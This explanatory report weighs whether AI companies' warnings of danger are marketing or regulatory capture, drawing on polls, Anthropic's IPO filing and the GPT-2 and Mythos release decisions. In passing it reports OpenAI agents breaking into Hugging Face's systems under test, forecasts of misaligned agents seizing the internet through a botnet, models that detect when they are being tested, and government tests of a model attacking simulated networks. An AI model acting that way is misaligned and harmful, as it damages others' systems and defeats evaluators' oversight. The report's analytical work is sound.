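# Are warnings about AI danger marketing or regulatory capture? The arguments and the replies

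## What do people mean when they call AI warnings marketing or regulatory capture?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) also issue some of the starkest warnings about it. Leaders of Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI might escape human control, and some have said that it might kill everyone. Many people doubt the warnings, or doubt that the companies issue them out of fear. These sceptics say that the warnings are good marketing, because a dangerous product sounds powerful, and that they may lead governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Economists call the second outcome regulatory capture, meaning regulation that officials make or bend to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, against the public interest.

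In this report, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out many steps of a task without a person approving each one. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

### Who warns, and of what

Warnings from company heads get most of the attention. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports both statements. Their employees can be blunter. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which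 is the work of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the technology journalist Carl Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

Many of the people who warn about AI have no frontier model to sell. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of machines smarter than people is like Russian roulette. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the research behind today's systems, left Google in 2023 to talk about the danger full time, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts. In early December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier development.

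The harms they describe vary widely, with extinction the most extreme. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* notes that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report included a section on how people might misuse the model to make bombs or mix dangerous chemicals. Anthropic has warned of biological weapons and mass unemployment. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) gives the passage in Spanish. He also worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

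Outsiders can check some of these warnings much more easily than others. A security researcher with access to a model can test whether it finds flaws in software, but nobody can measure the probability of extinction. The newsletter Big Technology calls the percentages that laboratory employees quote guesswork that looks like mathematics because it is expressed as a number. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that laboratory staff work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot yet observe. This early access is a reason to listen to them, but it also makes their claims hard to verify.

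### The sequence of events

- March 2023: Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others sign an open letter asking for a pause in the training of more powerful systems. Kommersant's article *Politico* traces the present case for a pause, that safety protocols should come first, back to this letter.
- May 2023: Hundreds of researchers and executives, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sign a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war.
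- October 2025: David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.
- Spring 2026: Anthropic limits access to its Mythos model on the ground that criminals could use it for hacking. OpenAI soon restricts a security tool of its own.
- June 2026: The US Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The restriction lasts only weeks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*.
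- July 2026: OpenAI agents under test break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic and says that it and OpenAI are "gambling with our lives".
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in which he calls for slower progress in AI capabilities. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agrees, and Musk writes "Dario is right".
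- 29 September 2026: The heads of the large AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic sells shares to the public for the first time and raises $81.3 billion, a record according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: Amodei asks Congress to put limits on frontier development into law. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorses a British call for a global pact on human control, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft says the same week that there is "no path forward without regulation". An Axios story that Ya Libnan reprinted collects the four statements.

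### What the sceptics claim

"Marketing" and "capture" can refer to several different accusations, and an answer to one may not answer the others. Astral Codex Ten sorts the suspicions about motive into hype, distraction and capture, and rejects all three. A fourth objection is about language.

The hype claim is that warnings about AI's dangers advertise how powerful it is. A buyer may reason that a model capable of wiping out humanity can also handle routine office work. Altman made this accusation against a competitor, Anthropic, when he called its limits on Mythos "fear-based marketing". Critics outside the industry make it too, and some extend it to journalists and academics. The historian Lee Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads exaggerated claims about what a technology can do.

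The capture claim is that safety laws favor large AI companies over start-ups. Much of the cost of compliance does not shrink with the size of the company, so a rule that a large company can easily afford may put a start-up out of business. Sacks is the best-known holder of this view. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes his October 2025 attack on Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in which he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He repeated the charge on 30 November 2026, when he wrote of Amodei's proposals: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar complaint. He called the plan "Skynet with a press office" (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026), a reference to the murderous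 computer in the *Terminator* films.

According to the distraction claim, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Newspapers and legislatures have limited time and space, so the more they give to extinction, the less they have for copied artwork, water use or lost jobs. A company could benefit from this without planning it. Some academic researchers also complain that a few technology leaders and famous scientists set the terms of the debate, and that the public learns little about what other researchers worry about.

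The objection about language is a charge of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental states to something that may not have them. On this view, a program that produces text does not "want", "scheme" or "deceive", and people who say it does have mistaken a description of its output for a description of a mind. A professor with no financial stake in AI could make this mistake as easily as a chief executive, so the objection does not depend on the speaker's motives. The claims about hype, capture and distraction are different because they concern what a speaker stands to gain or what a warning does to the debate. If the objection about language succeeds, it counts directly against the warnings that depend on the software having intentions.

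### Critics who want different things

People who agree that the companies have a self-interested motive still disagree about what to do. On the right, Sacks opposes creating a federal body to test models before release. He has compared the idea to a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices notorious for their queues, and he expects China to win if the United States adopts it. But in May 2025 he called loss of control and widespread job loss "legitimate things to worry about", while objecting that people were hyping them beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan piece that collects his remarks with approval, reports that his biggest worry is a superintelligence that a company has trained to regard itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions.

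People on the left disagree about the danger itself. Senator Bernie Sanders believes the warnings but distrusts the people who give them. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a speech in which he said that "a handful of the richest people in the world" make nearly all the decisions about AI. He proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence. Franzen, who describes himself as a progressive, thinks extinction is unlikely and is much more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who write as policy specialists, accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but they want Congress to create an expert agency that would also promote competition and protect personal data.

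Some of Anthropic's harshest critics think its warnings are too mild. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to the rest of the industry "woefully inadequate". Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator quoted by Albergotti, grants that Anthropic's staff are afraid but still calls the company hypocritical, because a safety-minded firm that builds AI makes building it look acceptable for anybody. Shapira and Sacks both say that Anthropic benefits from talk of danger, but Sacks concludes that the government should leave the industry alone, while Shapira objects to Anthropic building AI at all.

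### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether a warning is sincere, whether it serves the speaker, and whether it is true. The answers can differ, as they do for Amodei's forecast about the botnet.

Amodei is probably sincere, at least about the general danger. Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, who had spent years weighing corporate claims, wrote that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". Astral Codex Ten points to Amodei's part in a 62-page debate about superintelligence strategy in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed. But neither piece of evidence shows that he is sincere about the particular forecast. He could believe in the general danger and still have chosen the most sensational version of it for the headline, as Sacks alleges.

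It is less clear whether the forecast serves him. Amodei published it while Anthropic was preparing its share sale. Infobae observed that the only step in his plan that Anthropic would take alone was admitting outside evaluators, while any real slowing depended on other companies and governments. By 30 November, Anthropic had also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Big Technology argued the opposite in September, saying that warnings would make terrible marketing because they invite pauses, which threaten revenue.

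Amodei's forecast cannot be checked yet, because the period he named, March to September 2027, has not begun. Neither his sincerity nor his self-interest settles whether it is true. Sincere people often make bad forecasts, and if a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed, the warning is not evidence either way, and the danger has to be judged on other evidence.

The Mythos affair is similar. Altman mocked Anthropic's motives, which left open whether the model could help criminals. OpenAI then restricted its own security tool, perhaps because it saw a similar hazard, or because it had noticed how much publicity a restriction brings. Outsiders would need a test of what the tools can do to know whether the restrictions were needed.

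### What the public believes

Public First, a research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026 (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). Of these, 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Landymore calls the sceptics a loud minority, but he does not give the wording of the question. "Marketing stunt" is also a narrow phrase, so people who suspect regulatory capture, or who think the companies are both frightened and opportunistic, might well have answered no.

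Distrust of the companies also extends beyond the 26%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% of respondents must therefore both distrust those leaders and worry about the threat. When asked which troubled them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents, which puts the larger group closer to Franzen's view than to Amodei's.

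Two other surveys fit this pattern. In May 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted Musk's statements about existential risk to respondents and asked whether they trusted him to manage it. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him, and several mentioned, without being asked, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing, while 13% thought it would be a bad one. The September figures come from a period of unusually heavy coverage. Public First began its interviews the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed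 the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown.

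## Does warning of danger help to sell AI?

Critics, like the 26% of Americans who called the warnings a marketing stunt, assert that warning of danger helps to sell AI more often than they explain how. The argument is that a warning that AI could kill everyone implies that AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful. Powerful technology is valuable, so investors worry about missing the largest business of their lifetimes, and customers worry about competitors who buy before they do. The company that gave the warning also looks like a responsible place to invest, since it seems to understand the technology.

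### The argument and its weak point

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues that AI companies need to be selling something powerful enough to justify their enormous valuations and the capital behind them. He thinks their sales pitch has grown more frantic because AI is very expensive to build and its business model is still speculative. He accepts that the risks may be real, but argues that an honest warning can still serve as an advertisement, "intentional or not".

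Richard Seymour reaches a similar conclusion in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), using Lee Vinsel's idea of criti-hype. Vinsel's 2021 essay mainly described outside critics who took a company's boasts at face value and turned them into horror stories. Seymour applies the word to insiders. He does not doubt that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed, mean what they say. But he thinks their fear gives the companies a reason to exist, namely that worse people will build the technology if conscientious people do not. Such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

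Both critics are therefore making a claim about what the warnings do for business, and evidence about anyone's state of mind cannot refute it.

The argument that warnings help to sell AI is weakest where it infers that a powerful model must be valuable to customers. An office manager who hears that a model might resist being switched off has not learned that it can process invoices correctly, and may reasonably conclude that it is unreliable. Warnings of extinction also mostly concern future systems, while customers pay for present ones. The argument applies better to investors, because a share is a claim on future profits.

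The companies' own advertising fits this. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials he describes promote AI for organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or handling a eulogy. If marketing departments thought danger attracted ordinary consumers, their advertisements would probably include some of it.

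A more modest version of the argument is that a reputation for care helps to sell AI. An AP story, Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, calls the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential, in some ways, Anthropic's "main selling point", and notes that the company courts business customers by stressing safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) says that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and that the same thing sometimes happens with customers. He presents this as a way to make rivals behave better, but it is also a commercial advantage that depends on people believing AI carries risks.

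### What psychology can and cannot add

Older research makes it plausible that a warning could attract people. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published experiments in which people read descriptions of television programmes and rated how much they wanted to watch them. Labels that warned of violent content made violent programmes more attractive, which the researchers called the "forbidden fruit" effect. Labels that only stated the content did not make them as attractive.

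The other research dates from 1945, when Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield were studying persuasion for the US Army. They played soldiers a radio talk which argued that the war with Japan would last a long time. One version gave only the arguments for a long war, while the other also admitted the arguments for a short one. The admissions made the talk more persuasive to soldiers who had expected a short war, moving a net 48% of them towards a longer estimate, compared with 36% for the one-sided version. They made it less persuasive to soldiers who already expected a long war, moving a net 23%, compared with 52% for the one-sided version.

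Neither result applies well to AI. A violent film takes up an evening, and the violence is part of what the viewer wants. A company that buys software for its accounts department does not want the software to misbehave. Bushman and Stack also measured how much people wanted to watch a film, not whether they thought it was good or worth a high price. The wartime result is more relevant, since a company that admits its product is dangerous may sound honest to a doubtful listener. But a soldier had no reason to think the Army would profit from his estimate, whereas most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies.

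Researchers could easily test directly whether warnings help to sell AI. They could show two groups the same description of an AI product, add a warning of catastrophe for one group, and ask both how capable the product is and what they would pay for it. No published experiment seems to have done this, so the central step in the marketing argument rests on analogy.

### What the warnings have cost

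Big Technology thought the warnings made terrible marketing. It saw a clearer benefit for individual whistleblowers, who can expect podcast invitations, book deals and jobs with groups that oppose AI. Some of the harm to the companies is political. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that a majority of Americans see AI as bad for society. Nobody has shown that warnings caused this, and fears about jobs and data centres would probably have made AI unpopular without them.

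The politicians in Curi's article blame the executives. Senator John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI to the public. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, complained to Amodei in a letter about his "panic-inducing commentary". Even officials who favour AI told Curi they wished its founders would keep quiet and build their products safely. The industry needs permits for data centres and would like light regulation, so it gains little from these reactions.

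Anthropic and OpenAI's pledges in September to slow down also unsettled some of the start-ups that build on their models, according to Hornstein in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. A start-up whose product improves with each new model has an obvious reason to dislike a delay.

Outsiders can come closer to estimating the cost of the delays than any of the other costs. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, another AP story, reports his argument that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had forced the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had already moved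 dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Anthropic has published some of its accounts, so the revenue lost to the delay can be roughly estimated. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German article for investors, reports that the company's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, $5.4 billion more than in the second. Suppose that all of this growth came from new models and that the delay sets future growth back by six weeks. Six weeks is a little under half a quarter, so Anthropic would earn about $2.5 billion less in each quarter, or about 15% of its third-quarter revenue. The real figure is probably lower, since some growth comes from customers finding more uses for the models they already have. It could be higher if rivals use the time to take customers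 away.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese state control. These decisions must have cost the company something, but he has not given a figure.

OpenAI halted the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two months later, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly $12 billion (nearly 20%) below its target for the fourth quarter. The Wall Street Journal blamed the shortfall on the lukewarm reception of a later model, GPT-6.2, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether releasing Astra would have reduced the shortfall.

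Sam Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, "given everything happening with safety" (quoted in Wimbish and Dayen, 2026, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article for the American Prospect). Judging by the $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November from its public offering and a private sale of shares alongside it, OpenAI could have raised a very large sum. But it mostly postponed that money rather than giving it up. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI may list as early as 2027 and was meanwhile seeking private funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The main disadvantages of waiting were that a competitor went first and that the market might be worse next year.

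### A prospectus that mentions extinction

Anthropic's share sale is the closest thing to an experiment on whether warnings put investors off. In its prospectus, a document that any company must publish before selling shares to the public in the United States, Anthropic says that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), which carries a report by Reuters, who saw a draft in late September, says that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

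Anthropic's IPO filing gives an unusually large share of its pages to risks. The public version devotes 93 of its 335 pages to them, Boston 25 News reports, while SpaceX's filing for its own share sale in June used 38 of more than 250. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. Much of Anthropic's list covers routine risks, such as losing key staff or failing to get enough computing power.

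American securities law largely explains the warning. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, leaves out a material fact that it had to include. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company that lists a risk can later answer that it told buyers about it, and listing one more risk takes little effort. Anthropic had a particular reason to be thorough, because its chief executive had spent the autumn warning publicly about the danger, and a prospectus that left it out would have been hard to defend in court.

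Michael Hiltzik considers this explanation and two others in *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The company may have been prudent. It may have been "doom-bragging", his name for cynical talk about a product's spectacular power. Or it may have wanted to distract investors from its finances, since it lost more than $8 billion on $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025.

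The idea that the warnings are a distraction is not very convincing, because the same prospectus gives the figures for the loss. Bragging is harder to rule out. The founders write in their letter to investors that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself", and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* quotes the company's belief that the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI. But the risk section also contains unflattering admissions. Anthropic says that its models may detect when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can show, and that it does not know what return its spending on safety will bring. CBS News adds that, according to the filing, the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Marketing material would have left that out. Prudence is enough to explain most of the document.

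Investors were not deterred and ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the price rose from the $83 offer price to $97.17 by the end of the first day, 19 November. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that about half of the institutions that applied received nothing, even though the company had asked shareholders not to see their investment in "purely transactional terms". Each of the seven founders now has more than $20 billion on paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* notes that they have pledged to give 80% of it to charity.

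The warnings may not have attracted any of this money. In early October, just after the press reported the passage about extinction, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion. They cut the estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and cut it again when technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. The Paypers gives these figures. Both cuts had ordinary financial causes, and the early trading looks similar. Anthropic's shares fell 6.6% on 24 November, to below the offer price, during a general sell-off of AI stocks, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026).

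Critics can point to 30 November as evidence that the company's restraint is hardly a sacrifice. That morning Amodei announced the six-week delay and called for legal limits on frontier development, and the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value, far more than any plausible estimate of what the delay will cost.

However, other news that day could also have raised the price. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists reports that Anthropic was about to publish research on encryption, speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations, and the shares' entry into the MSCI indexes, which obliges funds that track those indexes to buy. The price had also risen on each of the two previous trading days. The jump shows that a six-week delay did not frighten shareholders, but not that they bought because of the warning.

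### Could the slowdown be a way to save money?

Another explanation is that the companies do want to slow down, but perhaps not for the sake of safety. Wimbish and Dayen suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' money so fast that a slowdown would come as a relief. The logic is sound, if limited. Each new model costs more to train than the last, but a company that stops alone will lose customers to the others. If they all slow down together, each saves money and none falls behind. A public warning about safety would be a respectable way to propose this.

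Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also looks for a business motive, and observes that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. This is hard to reconcile with the hype claim. Companies should advertise the race if investors reward the appearance of limitless power, but restraint if investors have begun to worry about the bill. If a critic uses whichever explanation suits the latest announcement, no announcement could count as evidence against the critic's view.

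The accounts only partly support the cash explanation. Anthropic's loss in 2025 was very large compared with its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, though, it lost $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to unaudited figures in *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*. The share sale then left it with about $230 billion in cash, so Anthropic was richer than it had ever been when Amodei announced the delay. It had also committed itself to about $900 billion of spending on computing power over the coming years, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to economise.

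OpenAI fits the explanation better, since its revenue hardly grew between late September and late November. Altman could not have known that when he postponed the share sale, although he may have seen weak forecasts. The motives were probably mixed, since executives already worried about safety would find it easier to agree to a slowdown that also helped their companies' finances.

### What marketing and sincerity predict

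The warnings don't fit a deliberate sales campaign, because they began before there was anything to sell. Amodei was arguing about superintelligence in 2013, and he says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so a sales motive cannot explain where his fear came from.

If the warnings were a marketing campaign, one would also expect them to stop once they began to hurt the company, whereas someone who believed them would continue. By late October, senators from the governing party were complaining, and officials were telling reporters that they wished the executives would be quiet. Five weeks later, Amodei published a longer essay than his first, in which he asked for binding law. Anthropic had completed its share sale by then and no longer needed to excite buyers.

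Sincere fear should also lead companies to make sacrifices, and Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It delayed a model and moved staff. But it released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the September essay, and it said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July, according to Business Standard. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they may use a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Nolan reports that Anthropic itself will try only 14 days. Amodei argues that a company that stops alone hands the lead to others, including authoritarian states. That may be right, but it also means that a frightened company would behave much like a merely prudent one.

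Serazio and Seymour claim that warnings help sales whatever the speaker intends. If they are right, buyers and investors should pay more because of the warnings. Anthropic's revenue and share price rose in a year full of warnings, but its coding tools also became very popular that year, and nobody has separated the two effects. The evidence is against a planned campaign, but it leaves open whether the warnings have helped Anthropic anyway, most plausibly by making a reputation for caution valuable.

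## When companies called a model too dangerous to release, were they right?

Critics who accuse AI companies of raising false alarms usually begin with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times) that OpenAI eventually released it "and nothing happened", except that people grew more curious about what the company was building. She cites this as a reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Mythos model.

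### GPT-2 and the harm that did not arrive

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, the model could continue it for a page or so, though a good result usually took a few tries and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam, and phishing messages that trick people into handing over passwords. It withheld the full model, the training data and the code, but published a technical paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the size.

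OpenAI's claim about GPT-2 was more cautious than critics tend to remember. The company called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, so it could only hope to buy time for discussion. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay that urged the company to publish the model, uses "too dangerous to release" to describe how the media covered the story. But the resemblance to 2026 is not a coincidence, because three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped to found Anthropic.

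OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. In the meantime it let outside researchers study the unreleased versions. Outsiders confirmed that the model could do much of what OpenAI feared. OpenAI reported in August that in a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged news articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 articles, so the result shows what a propagandist could do with GPT-2 rather than what GPT-2 could do alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write white supremacist or jihadist propaganda. More than five other groups told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2.

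When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some talk of using it for spam and phishing. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's longer report, gives the lack of misuse as one reason for publishing the larger versions. This evidence is limited because OpenAI gathered it itself, and the public had only the smaller versions before the full release. Olson's verdict covers the years since, and she is probably right that GPT-2 did little harm.

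The delay could still have been sensible, and it should be judged by what OpenAI knew in February 2019 and what people would lose by waiting. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay because fake media had never been so easy to produce, and nobody then knew how people would use the model. Nine months of waiting slowed some research but did the public very little harm. The delay also produced useful evidence. Readers in another Cornell survey rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the version that was already public, and OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

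The publicity around GPT-2 is harder to defend. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected in 2019 to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, held back a similar model himself. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". GPT-2's announcement was overblown, but that is weak evidence about whether a model built seven years later can break into computers.

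### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic's claims in April 2026 were much more specific. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

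The OpenBSD flaw shows the kind of reasoning this takes. When two computers exchange data, OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps that the other side has not yet acknowledged. An attacker could send a number so far outside the expected range that the calculation overflowed, and the number would then count as both below the gap and above everything received so far. OpenBSD would delete the only entry on the list and try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, crashing the machine.

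To attack a system, a hacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to do something the owner did not allow. Anthropic's researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company's previous best model, Opus 4.6, turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a remote computer and had a complete exploit by morning. The announcement also highlighted a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, but Carlini and colleagues thought that an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

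Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to eleven large partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix their systems before criminals had similar tools.

Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman compared this plan to building a bomb and then selling bomb shelters for $100 million to hand-picked customers. He also granted that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. He was wrong about the $100 million, which was the value of the usage that Anthropic was giving away, although participants would have to pay once they had used it up. He was right that Anthropic chose the customers, but the same complaint soon applied to OpenAI's own restricted security tool, which Fast Company mentioned alongside his remark.

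In April, outsiders had little evidence to check, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes of documents they were withholding. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. When Anthropic later publishes a document, readers can use its hash to confirm that it existed in April, but not that it is correct.

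### Tests of Mythos as an attacker

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, made the most useful early check. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across the 10. No model had finished before, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

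AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result also suggests that the newer version is more capable.

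The tests were easier than a real attack. AISI gave the model access to a simulated network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it was inside their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Banks and power companies, which Anthropic's announcement mentions, should mostly be better defended than the simulated network.

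Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, objected that Mythos was near the existing trend and that the reaction was out of proportion. His objection has some support, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did. But when the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to people comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

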